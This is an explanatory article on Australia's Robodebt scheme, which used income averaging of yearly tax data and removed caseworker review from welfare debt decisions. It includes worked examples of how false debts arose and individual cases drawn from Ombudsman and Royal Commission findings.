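# Australia's Robodebt scheme and the removal of human review from welfare debt decisions

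## Welfare payments, income data and debt checks before 2015

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government, between 2015 and 2019, used yearly tax records to infer that current and former welfare recipients had under-declared their wages, and demanded money back. Officials had previously checked such cases against real pay records. Under Robodebt the government relied on a formula that spread a year's earnings evenly over the year, and left recipients to disprove the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, found in July 2023 that the formula, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991. By then the government had agreed to repay $746 million (all sums are in Australian dollars) to some 381,000 people, according to the overview chapter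 of the commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Few governments have left so full a record of the results of removing officials from individual decisions about people's money. Much of the later Australian debate about automated government decisions starts from this case.

### The fortnightly income test

Australia pays unemployment, student and parenting benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. A recipient can earn up to a set amount, the income free area, and keep the full payment. Each dollar earned above that amount reduces the payment by a fixed fraction of a dollar, called the taper. The dollar values differ between payments and change over time, and some payments have more than one taper. In the simplest case, a person who earns Y in a fortnight receives the full payment B if Y is no more than the free area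 F, and otherwise receives B − t × (Y − F), where t is the taper, or zero if the result is negative.

Two people who earn the same amount over four weeks can be legally entitled to different payments, depending on when they earned it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full fortnightly payment is $500, the free area is $100 and the taper is 50 cents in the dollar. Someone who earns $300 in each of two fortnights loses $100 each time and receives $800 in all. Someone who earns nothing in the first fortnight and $600 in the second receives $500 and then $250, or $750 in all.

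Parliament deliberately based the test on fortnightly income. Income support exists to help people when they are short of money, so a person who earns little or nothing in a fortnight should get help in that fortnight. The Act's rate calculators, the rules for working out a payment, therefore use the actual amount a person earned in the fortnight, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Later amendments made further allowance for irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the commission and summarised it in Austaxpolicy, counted more than 20 changes since 1980 meant to encourage recipients into part-time and casual jobs. They include the Working Credit and a more generous Income Bank for students, which let people build up credit in fortnights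 when they earn little and use it to offset later earnings.

For the test to work, recipients had to declare their earnings to Centrelink, the federal program that pays income support. This was hard because a casual worker's hours might change every week, and an employer's pay period might straddle two Centrelink fortnights, so that no single payslip gave the figure the form asked for. The Royal Commission accepted that some inaccuracy was hard to avoid, and Holmes wrote in the report's preface that the evidence showed fraud in the welfare system to be minuscule.

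A wrong declaration creates a debt only if it leads Centrelink to pay more for a fortnight than the Act allowed, and the government can recover that excess. In the example above, a person who forgot to declare $60 of earnings would owe nothing, because $60 falls within the free area. Centrelink also has to assess each fortnight separately. An interviewee in *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales Law Society, explained that Centrelink must satisfy itself that the person improperly received the benefit in the particular fortnight, and that nobody can do this from an annual figure.

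The Act also provided for a ten per cent "recovery fee" on some debts. Before Robodebt, an officer could add the fee if satisfied that the person had refused or failed to give information about their income, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare it, without a reasonable excuse.

### The departments and the tax data

Two departments shared responsibility for these payments. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Centrelink, which paid benefits, checked them and collected debts. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and legislation. DHS staff designed Robodebt, while DSS was responsible for advising whether the law permitted it. DHS became Services Australia on 29 May 2019 and an executive agency on 1 February 2020, according to a Commonwealth Ombudsman report excerpted by barnoldlaw (2021). The Ombudsman investigates complaints about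 federal agencies.

The income figures came from a third body, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). Under the "pay as you go" (PAYG) system, employers withhold tax from wages and report to the ATO how much they paid each worker over the financial year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June. A yearly total is enough for tax purposes because income tax is calculated yearly. Employers also reported a period of employment, but they could give it as the whole financial year. The records could therefore show a person who worked only from September to November as having earned a single sum over twelve months.

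A PAYG total is the sum of about 26 fortnightly amounts. Many different sets of amounts add up to the same total, so the total alone cannot be used to work out what a person earned each fortnight. Dividing the total equally gives the correct amounts only if the person earned exactly the same every fortnight over exactly the period the employer reported, and confirming that requires other evidence.

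People with stable incomes were rare among those Robodebt affected. Whiteford analysed DSS records for 2010–11 to 2018–19 on the main payments for students, parents and the unemployed. These payments covered about 91 per cent of the people whose discrepancies the government reviewed between 2016 and 2019. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income stayed stable over a financial year was under 3 per cent for youth payments, around 5 per cent for Newstart (then the main unemployment benefit) and for Austudy (a student payment), and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. More than 90 per cent of those with variable income had periods when it was over $100 a fortnight above or below their average, and more than 80 per cent had periods when the gap exceeded $200.

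Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. Newstart had around 783,000 recipients at the start of 2015–16; about 500,000 people joined during the year and 325,000 left. Students are an especially awkward case because the academic year begins early in the calendar year, about halfway through the tax year. Someone who worked full time from July to December and then stopped work to study would have a substantial PAYG total for the year but no wages while on a student payment. DSS held the data behind Whiteford's findings throughout, so the government could have run much the same analysis before Robodebt started.

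### Data matching from 2001 to 2014

PAYG data could still properly be used to identify welfare payment files that deserved a closer look. Centrelink piloted a comparison of its records with ATO income data in 2001, and the full program began in 2004. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the ATO looked for welfare recipients in its payroll and tax data, verified their identities and returned the matched records to DHS, which searched them for discrepancies. A discrepancy was a difference between the earnings employers reported for a person and the earnings that person had declared to Centrelink.

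The fullest contemporary account of this earlier system is *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, on his office's investigation of Robodebt. According to the report, data matching found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. DHS ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000 of the most serious. A compliance officer reviewed the file, contacted the recipient and, where necessary, required the employer to hand over pay records. DHS did not investigate the rest because of the staff time and money that manual investigation took. The Royal Commission found that officers seldom averaged a yearly income figure, and that when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result would be reliable.

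Nobody knew how many of the discrepancies DHS had not examined involved a real debt, but there were reasons to expect a lower proportion than among the files it had selected. Glenn found that even in the manual system, about 20 per cent of cases ended without a debt after the department contacted the recipient, although these were the cases ranked highest for risk.

DHS could store its matched data from 2010–11 onward, so uninvestigated discrepancies began to accumulate. By early 2015 the department had counted 866,857 possible overpayments for the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. Officers would have needed more than four decades to investigate them all at a rate of 20,000 a year.

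People in government saw the unreviewed discrepancies as money waiting to be collected. The Royal Commission objected, in the overview chapter that Tasmanian Times reprinted, that a discrepancy did not necessarily indicate an overpayment, and that the 20,000 or so files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money there was to find. The second point is an inference, but a reasonable one, since DHS had chosen those files for their high risk and large discrepancies. It suggests that the old system was less wasteful than the raw numbers imply, because DHS may have been recovering most of what was worth recovering by investigating one case in fifteen.

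### Fixed rules, automated decisions and human review

The Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, although its name and the way it is discussed in public can give the impression that an artificial intelligence went wrong. The Royal Commission asked Elea Wurth, a partner at the consulting firm Deloitte, for a technical study of the system. Wurth told a hearing in March 2023 that it was a "relatively basic" piece of automation with no capacity to learn from its mistakes, as reported in The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023). The software consisted of business rules, which are written instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The commission's final report, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid" and noted that its rules would stay in place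 until people changed them.

Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, described the scheme in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. That description fits the rules, which officials wrote and ministers approved, but it fits individual cases less well. Officials decided once, in general terms, how to treat a missing payslip, and for a great many recipients no official then decided anything about the case itself.

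Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make, or help make, an administrative decision. This broad definition includes the 2004 matching program, in which a computer selected files and an officer decided what to do about them. The automated form of Robodebt went much further. If a recipient did not respond, the system could calculate a debt and send the notice without an officer looking at the file.

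Human review means a check by an official who can look at the evidence in one case and change the outcome before it takes effect. An appeal against a debt notice does not count, however thorough it is, because the person already has a debt on record by then and may be getting calls from a debt collector. Staff involvement alone does not count either. In the first year of Robodebt, before the online system was ready, officers did the calculations by hand, but these cases still lacked human review because officers no longer asked employers for pay records and, if a recipient failed to reply, averaged the tax figure just as the software later would.

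### Official names and phases

Robodebt is an unofficial name. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for staff who answer the public's questions, gives the program's overall title as the Income Compliance Program. Some documents use the name of one phase for the whole program. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred to it by the Royal Commission, applies "Online Compliance Intervention" to everything from 2015 onward, which can make its dates look inconsistent with other accounts. The approximate dates below follow the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Letters Patent*, the August 2022 instrument that set up the inquiry, with details from Glenn and the commission's overview chapter.

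- **Early 2015 to 30 June 2015:** pilot programs.
- **From 1 July 2015:** PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention. Staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies.
- **1 July 2016 to 10 February 2017:** Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the automated version. DHS began with about 1,000 cases and moved to the full rollout in September 2016.
- **11 February 2017 to 30 September 2018:** Employment Income Confirmation.
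- **After 30 September 2018:** Check and Update Past Income. On 19 November 2019 the Minister for Government Services announced that the government would stop raising debts solely on the basis of PAYG data.

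## How income averaging worked and why it produced false debts

DHS converted a PAYG total into fortnightly amounts by assuming that the person had earned the money at an even rate. It then worked out what Centrelink would have paid someone with that fortnightly income, and treated anything Centrelink had paid above that amount as a debt.

### From a yearly total to a debt

The most exact account of the arithmetic comes from a court case. Deanna Amato, a former student, sued over a debt in 2019, and lawyers for both sides settled the text of the Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which describes how DHS handled cases like Amato's in 2017 and 2018. DHS began with a rough comparison to pick out cases. It added up the year's earnings from each employer for whom the person had worked while on benefit, multiplied the total by the share of the year the person had spent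 on benefit, and set the answer against the earnings the person had declared. For someone on benefit for three months, that meant a quarter of the year's wages. If the figures differed, DHS wrote to the person. If no explanation arrived, it calculated the debt in five steps:

1. Divide the earnings the employer reported by the number of days in the period of employment the employer gave.
2. Multiply the result by 14 to get an average fortnightly income.
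3. Put that average in place of the income the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Work out the payment due to someone with that income.
5. Subtract this from what Centrelink had paid for the fortnight, and add up the differences.

Amato's employer, a café, had reported wages of $24,811 for the 366 days from 1 July 2011 to 30 June 2012. That comes to $67.79 a day, or $949.05 a fortnight. Amato had been on Austudy only from autumn 2012, after starting a full-time course, and had declared the café wages each fortnight. DHS replaced each declaration with $949.05 and calculated a debt of $2,924.28.

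In symbols, let E be the earnings the employer reported and d the number of days in the reported period. The average fortnightly income, a, is then

a = 14 × E ÷ d

As a single formula, the simplified income test given earlier pays a person who earns y in a fortnight

P(y) = max(0, B − t × max(0, y − f))

where B is the full payment, f the free area and t the taper. The alleged debt is

D = the sum, over all fortnights on benefit, of (amount paid − P(a))

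The payment rule was sound. Glenn examined the business rules behind the online system and found that they matched the law's treatment of leave pay, allowances and income credits, and that the system could calculate a debt correctly if someone entered the actual income for each fortnight. The false debts came from using average income where the Act required the actual income for that fortnight.

Under the OCI, DHS averaged the income of people who did not reply by the due date, and also of many who did. If someone filled in some fortnights and left others blank, the system spread the rest of the year's income over the blanks. If someone entered figures outside set tolerances and could not verify them, DHS used the tax data. If someone confirmed online that the yearly total was right, the system treated this as agreement to average it. Glenn described a casual security guard, "Mr S", who said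 he had claimed Newstart only for periods when he did not work. He accepted the tax figure because it was correct for the year, and received a debt notice for $3,777.43. DHS later reduced the debt to zero.

### The period over which DHS spread the income

DHS averaged income over the period of employment the employer had reported. Employers could report the whole financial year, so DHS often spread the income across all twelve months, according to the Royal Commission's overview chapter, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes averaging over every fortnight of the year as though this were the general method. That is a simplification, but it is accurate for cases in which employers gave no narrower dates.

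The difference could decide whether a debt existed. "Ms H", a case in Glenn's report, told the Ombudsman's office that she left a job in November 2010, moved away and then claimed Newstart, telling Centrelink at the time that the job had ended. The tax record listed her as working there for all of 2010–11. DHS averaged the wages across the year, which put income into months when she had none from that job. The resulting notice, which also covered a second employer and the following year, demanded $5,874.53. This debt, too, fell to zero on reassessment.

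Averaging could be wrong even when the start and finish dates were accurate. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for the same employer for two weeks in each holiday break. The employer may report a single period from the first day of work to the last, including the long gaps between jobs. After averaging, the student appears to earn a small, steady wage through every term.

### Worked examples

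The examples keep the invented values used earlier: B = $500, f = $100 and t = 0.5.

For example, a person might earn $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claim no benefit. The job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights the person accurately reports no earnings and Centrelink correctly pays the full $500 each fortnight. But the employer has reported the job as lasting the whole year, so DHS divides the $20,800 in wages by 26 and gets $800 a fortnight. Someone earning $800 is due 500 − 0.5 × 700 = $150. DHS concludes that it overpaid by $350 in each fortnight on benefit, creating a false debt of 13 × $350 = $4,550. A ten per cent recovery fee would bring the demand to $5,005. The initial comparison would readily have picked out this case, since half of the year's wages is $10,400 and the person had declared nothing.

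Now suppose a second person also earned $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, but hid the wages and claimed the full benefit during that time, then had neither work nor benefit for the other half of the year. The correct payment at $1,600 is zero, so this person owes 13 × $500 = $6,500. DHS would have had the same yearly total, the same reported period and the same 13 payments of $500 against declarations of zero, so it would have calculated the same debt, $4,550. The honest person owed nothing, and the dishonest person owed $1,950 more than DHS calculated. Glenn likewise noted that averaging worked in some people's favour and overstated the debts of others.

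People who stayed on benefit all year could also receive false debts. The size of these debts depends on how DHS treated fortnights in which the average implied that Centrelink had paid too little. Each person in the table is on benefit for 26 fortnights, alternates between two levels of earnings, declares them honestly, and owes nothing.

| Earnings in alternate fortnights | Correct total, as paid | Total implied by averaging | False debt if underpaid fortnights are ignored | False debt if they are offset |
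|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 and $600 | $7,800 | $7,800 | $650 | None |
| $0 and $1,000 | $7,150 | $7,800 | $2,600 | None (apparent underpayment of $650) |
| $0 and $1,600 | $6,500 | $3,900 | $4,550 | $2,600 |

In the middle row, Centrelink correctly paid $500 for each fortnight without work and $50 for each of the others. The average income is $500 a fortnight, which would reduce the payment to $300. Under averaging, Centrelink appears to have overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and underpaid $250 in each of the other 13. If DHS counts only the overpayments, it calculates a debt of $2,600. If it counts both, the person appears to have received $650 too little, because averaging applies the $100 free area in every fortnight, including those in which the person had no earnings to use it on.

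Offsetting would not have fixed the problem. In the bottom row, the person's payment reaches zero at earnings of $1,100, so the last $500 earned in each fortnight with work does not affect it. Averaging moves some of that money into the fortnights without work, where it does reduce the payment. A false debt of $2,600 therefore remains even after every underpaid fortnight has been credited. Offsetting would not have helped the half-year worker either, because they had no underpaid fortnights to credit.

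The evidence on which method DHS used is thin and comes from Amato's case, but it suggests that DHS ignored underpayments. DHS had paid Amato nothing for the fortnight from 21 March to 3 April 2012, although she was entitled to Austudy, but it calculated her debt as if it had paid her. It therefore demanded $2,924.28 in supposed overpayments, more than the $2,882.20 it had paid her in total. After Amato telephoned in February 2019, a compliance officer removed the fortnight, which reduced the debt to $2,504.42. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) point out that the officer did not credit her with the missing payment. Later that year, after she had gone to court, DHS obtained records from the café and her bank and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $482.83 and $3.81 in two others. Overall, it had underpaid her by $485.16.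 DHS told her that she owed $1.48 and that it was waiving the debt.

Staff made both of those decisions, and the large underpayment was an administrative mistake in a single file. The case does not prove that the software ignored underpaid fortnights for everyone. The agreed facts record only that DHS aggregated the fortnightly differences, which is consistent with either method.

### When averaging gives the right answer

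Averaging gives the right result for people with perfectly even earnings and correctly reported dates. For others, it can still be correct by chance. This happens if a person's real and averaged earnings are both below the free area in every fortnight on benefit, so that the full payment, B, is due either way, or if both are always high enough to reduce the payment to zero.

The overpayments and underpayments that averaging produces cancel exactly for a person who is on benefit all year and whose earnings always stay between the free area and the point where the payment runs out, as in the table's top row. This is because each extra dollar within that range reduces the payment by the same fraction. This case may explain why the method could look reasonable to someone thinking in yearly totals. But it works only if underpayments are offset against overpayments, and only in the simplified model.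 Real payments could have more than one taper, and the Working Credit and the student Income Bank made one fortnight's payment depend on earnings in earlier ones.

People with steady pay could still be given false debts because the system had other faults. The commission's overview chapter records that the OCI sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and that it counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Glenn mentions a worker who declares wages from "Maccas" when the tax record has the company's proper name. With the invented figures above, someone who earned and declared a steady $300 a fortnight would be due $400. If the system counted the wages twice, it would use $600, allow only $250, and produce a false debt of $3,900 over a year.

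### Whiteford's evidence on recipients' earnings

Averaging requires steady incomes, and the Royal Commission asked Peter Whiteford how many recipients had them. The terms of reference for his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published in March 2023, included assessing whether averaging was a reasonably accurate measure of fortnightly income and whether the information available in 2015 would have revealed any problem.

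The DSS records described earlier show that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income, so averaging was almost certainly inaccurate for most of them. If a payment falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned, averaging can create a false debt of up to $100 for a single fortnight in which a person earned $200 less than their average. These errors could add up over the 26 fortnights in a year.

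According to Whiteford's summary in Austaxpolicy, Newstart and Youth Allowance recipients made up 75 per cent of those affected by Robodebt, and only 20 to 40 per cent of people on these payments had earnings while receiving them. The rest were like the half-year worker in the first example. Unless they had concealed a job from Centrelink, any wages that averaging assigned to their benefit fortnights came from work at another time of the year.

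These figures describe everyone on the payments, but DHS did not choose its cases at random. It looked for people whose yearly wages, scaled down to their time on benefit, exceeded what they had declared. That comparison finds people who hid earnings, but also people who worked and claimed benefits in different parts of the year, for whom averaging is least suitable. The people DHS selected may well have had less steady incomes than recipients in general, although Whiteford's summary gives no separate figure for them.

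Officials could have known in 2015 that many casual workers had irregular earnings. Whiteford cites official statistics for 2014 showing that nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week and about 53 per cent had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, proportions that had hardly changed since 2008. DHS did not need these statistics, because its own operational guidelines, quoted by Glenn, warned that averaging over 12 months would not give a correct result for someone who worked part of the year and was due the full rate at other times, and that the result might be wrong if income varied greatly. The guidelines told staff to find out when a person had worked and to average income only over those periods. Whiteford, who wrote an article about income averaging in 2017, remembers thinking that Centrelink could not possibly have done it.

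### How often averaged debts were wrong

False debts were likely where income varied, and DHS could have estimated how many there were by obtaining pay records for a sample of averaged debts. Glenn asked whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and DHS said it had not. He concluded that the department could not say how many debts were wrong, in which direction or by how much, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied.

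The figure most often quoted in early 2017 was 20 per cent, which critics called the system's error rate. It was the share of people sent a first letter about a discrepancy who explained it and ended up with no debt. Glenn objected to the label because asking someone to explain a discrepancy is different from sending them a wrong bill. He was also somewhat reassured that the share was about the same as under the old manual system, which ranged from 17 to 26 per cent between 2007 and 2010.

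Glenn was right about the label, but the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The OCI included lower-risk files that the manual system had left alone, and Glenn's report acknowledges that these may have contained more discrepancies that were not debts. The share of people cleared would therefore be expected to rise, but it did not. A likely reason is that people had to reply to be cleared, and many did not. The 20 per cent figure excludes every false debt sent to someone who never replied.

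Department of Human Services (DHS) figures quoted in the overview chapter show that by 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI). Some of those people will have owed money. DHS had good reason to expect a share that high. In its 2015 pilot of about 2,600 people, only 40 per cent made contact after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead on the tax data. Including the 60 per cent who did not make contact, roughly 80 per cent of cases therefore relied on the employer's total.

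The pilot also produced a debt in 69.6 per cent of cases, at an average of $2,546.21, but DHS had calculated many of those debts by averaging, so the result cannot show whether averaging was accurate. Only 2 per cent of people appealed. When DHS wrote up the pilot, its review officers had finished eight appeals and changed the outcome in seven, which the department attributed mostly to slight miscalculations. Eight appeals are too few to estimate how often a review would change the outcome. The low appeal rate is weak evidence that the debts were accurate, because people did not know how DHS had calculated them or, in some cases, that they had a debt.

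Individual cases show how large the errors could be. Glenn reports five complaints in which DHS recalculated an OCI debt after the person supplied payslips or other details. The last row shows Amato's debt, from the next phase of the scheme.

| Person | Debt first raised | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 |
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 |
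| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 |
| Deanna Amato | $2,924.28 | $1.48 (waived) |

DHS had demanded about $16,200 in total from the five complainants, of which about $1,200 remained, a fall of roughly 93 per cent. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so this percentage is not a reliable estimate for the whole scheme. However, the table would omit people with equally wrong debts who had lost their payslips or simply paid.

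Glenn was nevertheless satisfied that OCI debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". This is defensible only as a statement that the software calculated as instructed. It is little evidence of whether people owed the money, because for most of them the information available was a yearly total. Six years later, the Royal Commission concluded that the method's results were frequently inaccurate, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, which gives no percentage. By then the government had cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the amount was correct, so the number of cancelled debts doesn't show how many were wrong.

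## What caseworkers checked and what the automated system removed

DHS told the Ombudsman's office that it had been averaging yearly income since the early 1980s. But before 2015, its guidelines allowed this only after an officer had tried every other way of finding out what the person earned. Ms H's debt of $5,874.53 later fell to zero, and enough is known about her file to compare the two systems by following it through both the old process and the OCI.

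### Ms H's case under the old process

Ms H's tax record gave the wrong finishing date for her job at "business M". Under the old process, as Glenn describes it, a compliance officer would have started with her Centrelink file. The file recorded that Centrelink had contacted business M on 6 December 2010 and confirmed that Ms H had finished there on 26 November. An officer who found that entry could have corrected the dates without contacting anyone.

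If the file had not settled the matter, the officer would have contacted Ms H. Officers resolved many simple mismatches at this stage, for example by looking up a business number to connect a shop's trading name with the company that owned it. If an overpayment still seemed likely, the officer sent a legal notice under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 requiring payslips or other documents. DHS could suspend or cancel the payment of a current recipient who ignored the notice, and a former recipient who failed to comply without a reasonable excuse faced up to 12 months in prison.

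If the documents did not arrive or were insufficient, the officer used the department's legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. If the employer had none, the officer could try other third parties. The officer then entered the real fortnightly amounts into a debt calculator called Multical, and DHS decided whether the person owed anything only after that.

The officer was also supposed to decide whether to add the ten per cent recovery fee. It is unclear how much judgement this involved in practice. In his main text, Glenn describes the officer weighing whether the person had a reasonable excuse, but he says in a footnote that until shortly before his report, DHS had added the fee automatically to all debts except those of exempt groups and people who gave a personal reason for the error.

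Under the old process, officers would probably never have opened Ms H's file or contacted her. The OCI took the files left over after officers had dealt with those at highest risk. Her case came up in September 2016, which suggests that it had ranked too low for an officer to open.

### The same case in the OCI

Software selected cases for the OCI by how long the person had been on benefit that year and how large the discrepancy was, above a minimum that DHS kept confidential. Centrelink sent Ms H its standard first letter on 30 September 2016. These letters went to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to the last postal address on file. DHS gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their employment income, creating a myGov account first if they didn't have one. The system sent a reminder after 14 days without a response.

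Ms H did not respond. After the deadline, the system averaged her wages from business M over the whole year, calculated a debt and issued a notice. No officer had to open her file, so nobody saw the 2010 entry.

People who went online worked through several screens showing the tax data, which they could correct. They had to declare that their answers were true and saw a warning about criminal penalties for false information. The software accepted answers within set tolerances and flagged others as errors for a compliance officer, who either fixed the problem and returned the case to the system or assessed it by hand. Under the OCI, officers therefore worked mostly on exceptions. They were least likely to look at the cases of people who never replied or who agreed that the yearly total was correct.

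The system also added the recovery fee automatically if the person did not respond, or answered "no" when asked whether personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income correctly. People saw this question before they knew they had a debt, so someone who believed they had declared everything properly had no reason to answer "yes". Between July 2016 and January 2017, DHS added the fee to 97,596 of 136,722 debts, or 71 per cent, according to Michael Manthorpe's *Implementation Report* (2019), the Ombudsman's follow-up to Glenn's investigation.

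DHS recovered debts from current recipients by reducing their payments. If former recipients did not agree to a repayment plan, DHS could send the debt to a collection agency or take their tax refund. Ms H asked for a reassessment online on 3 November and uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. A compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked at business M all year. The next day she received a letter, also sent in error, telling her that she did not need to do anything more. On 2 December a collection agency demanded the full $5,874.53 immediately.

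When Ms H telephoned on 8 December, staff directed her back to the website. Five days later, an officer told her that nothing could be done without payslips and a separation certificate, and that she was responsible for contacting the employer. She had already tried, but the business had changed owners several times. An officer reassessed the case manually and reduced the debt to zero on 18 January 2017. DHS admitted to several mistakes, including its failure to stop the online process and have an officer call her once she said she had left the job.

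### Five differences from earlier practice

The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, identifies five differences between Robodebt and the earlier reviews:

1. DHS treated the PAYG figure as its main evidence of earnings, and could raise a debt from it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.
2. Recipients had to disprove the figure, whereas officers had previously examined the file, spoken to the person and used legal powers to find out whether a debt existed.
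3. DHS averaged the figure automatically unless it received and accepted other information. Officers had used averaging only in limited circumstances.
4. DHS expected most cases to run entirely online, with as little work by its own staff as possible.
5. DHS pursued several past years together, going back about five years, where it had previously reviewed one year at a time.

The commission regarded the use of unconfirmed PAYG data as the major change, but the changes depended on one another. DHS could examine every stored discrepancy only if its staff stopped doing the slow work that produced reliable figures. Glenn found that the main efficiencies would come from sending letters automatically, moving calculations online, having recipients enter their own data and no longer asking employers for records. In his view, the project transferred complex fact-finding from the department to the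 individual.

DHS had made most of these changes by July 2015, a year before the OCI began. Instead of legal notices, staff running the manual version sent ordinary letters with a phone number and gave people 21 days to call. Everyone who called spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation, make a judgement and enter the right figures. Glenn thought the project team had failed to recognise how much would change without that conversation. The Royal Commission later called the removal of the human element from the scheme "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a later Commonwealth Ombudsman report on job-seeker payments.

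DHS replaced the legal notices with letters that were not formal demands under the Act, although they used phrases such as "You need to tell us". A person who ignored one no longer risked prosecution. But DHS now raised a debt when it got no answer, whereas previously an officer would have contacted the employer.

### Proving earnings from years earlier

The first cases covered the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. The government added two more years in its 2015 mid-year budget update and another three in the 2016–17 update. People therefore had to account for individual fortnights up to five years earlier, and Glenn refers to records six or seven years old.

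Few people had reason to keep such records. When the OCI began, the DHS website advised people to keep employment records for six months. The ATO required people with simple tax affairs to keep theirs for two years. DHS later told people to keep their records indefinitely, but this came too late for anyone who had already thrown away payslips from 2011.

Former employers were often no help. Some had gone out of business or replaced their payroll systems, and others refused to cooperate or had paid in cash. Some people had worked for a former partner or relative, and the relationship had ended badly or involved violence. The Royal Commission noted that others did not want to approach an old employer because they would have to reveal that they had been on welfare.

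Bank statements were the obvious substitute, and DHS told the Ombudsman that it had always accepted them when nothing better was available. But Mr S, the security guard whose employer had gone out of business, said Centrelink had told him it would not take them, and Glenn's office received similar complaints. Statements could also cost money to obtain, and they show pay after tax, while the income test uses pay before tax. Community Legal Centres Australia adds that, according to evidence given to the commission, Centrelink refused to review some debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements.

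DHS told "Ms C", who studied and worked for several employers in 2013, that she owed $4,386.09. One employer had closed and another had archived its records. After a collection agency demanded payment, she agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week. DHS then reassessed the debt by hand and reduced it to $507.55.

DHS could legally require employers and banks to produce records, but recipients could not. Glenn considered it unreasonable and unfair to leave the job of getting records to people who needed evidence from several years earlier or were unable to obtain it. His criticism applies most strongly to former recipients, who had correctly stopped dealing with Centrelink when they found work and had no warning that they would later need to prove anything.

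### Letters, phone calls and the online portal

Many of those former recipients had moved. DHS wrote to them at the addresses it held, and the 2015 pilot had shown that most people would not make contact. "Ms B" had been on Newstart for six weeks in 2010–11 before she started a full-time job. While she was overseas, DHS sent its letters to her parents' house, where she had not lived for years.

Electronic delivery caused similar problems. "Ms G" had set up a myGov account for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A few days before she gave birth, she found Centrelink's letters there, but DHS had already raised a debt. She emailed on 14 November 2016 to ask for an explanation, and an officer tried once to reach her. On 2 December the system referred the debt to a collection agency because she had not arranged to pay.

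DHS left the compliance team's phone number out of its first letters. The Royal Commission found that staff did this to force people online, drawing on "behavioural insights", or research into how people respond to official messages. Many people called Centrelink's general lines instead, where they waited longer and often spoke to staff who knew little about the system. "Mr R" said he was told he would have to use a computer without help if he went to an office. His file, like many others, contained an instruction to refer him to his online account. DHS added the number to its letters on 20 January 2017, two weeks after the Ombudsman's office recommended it.

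People who reached the portal could still have trouble using it. DHS had not tested the screens with recipients before launch, uploads failed, and at times the platform went down. "Ms D" had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She accepted the yearly total and received a debt of $2,203.24. By her account, she asked for a reassessment on 3 November 2016 and got a text message at 2 am the next day confirming the original decision. A specialist officer later used her payslips to recalculate the debt as $332.21.

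Debt notices told people the amount and directed them online for details. According to the commission's overview, nobody could understand from a notice how DHS had calculated the debt. DHS maintained that the portal contained an explanation, but Ms D never found one, and staff could not always give one. "Mr J" spent more than an hour and a half on three phone calls about a debt of $92.28. During the first, an officer told him the calculation appeared to be wrong and he didn't need to do anything. Two days later he received a demand for payment. DHS removed the debt after he told an officer what he had earned.

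### Vulnerability flags

DHS intended to keep vulnerable people out of the fully automated process. It planned to send them a separate letter with a phone number, and an officer would then complete the review or help them through it. To find them, DHS relied mainly on "vulnerability indicators", flags on a job seeker's file for problems such as mental illness, homelessness, addiction or poor literacy. It also checked for people who lived in remote areas or needed an interpreter.

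Centrelink had originally created these flags to help staff judge whether someone could meet the conditions for unemployment benefits, such as looking for work. An officer had to complete a long assessment before adding one. A person could be well enough to look for work and still be unable to reconstruct several years of wages through a website. For former recipients, DHS looked at whether a flag had existed when the alleged debt arose, so someone who became ill after leaving benefits might not have one.

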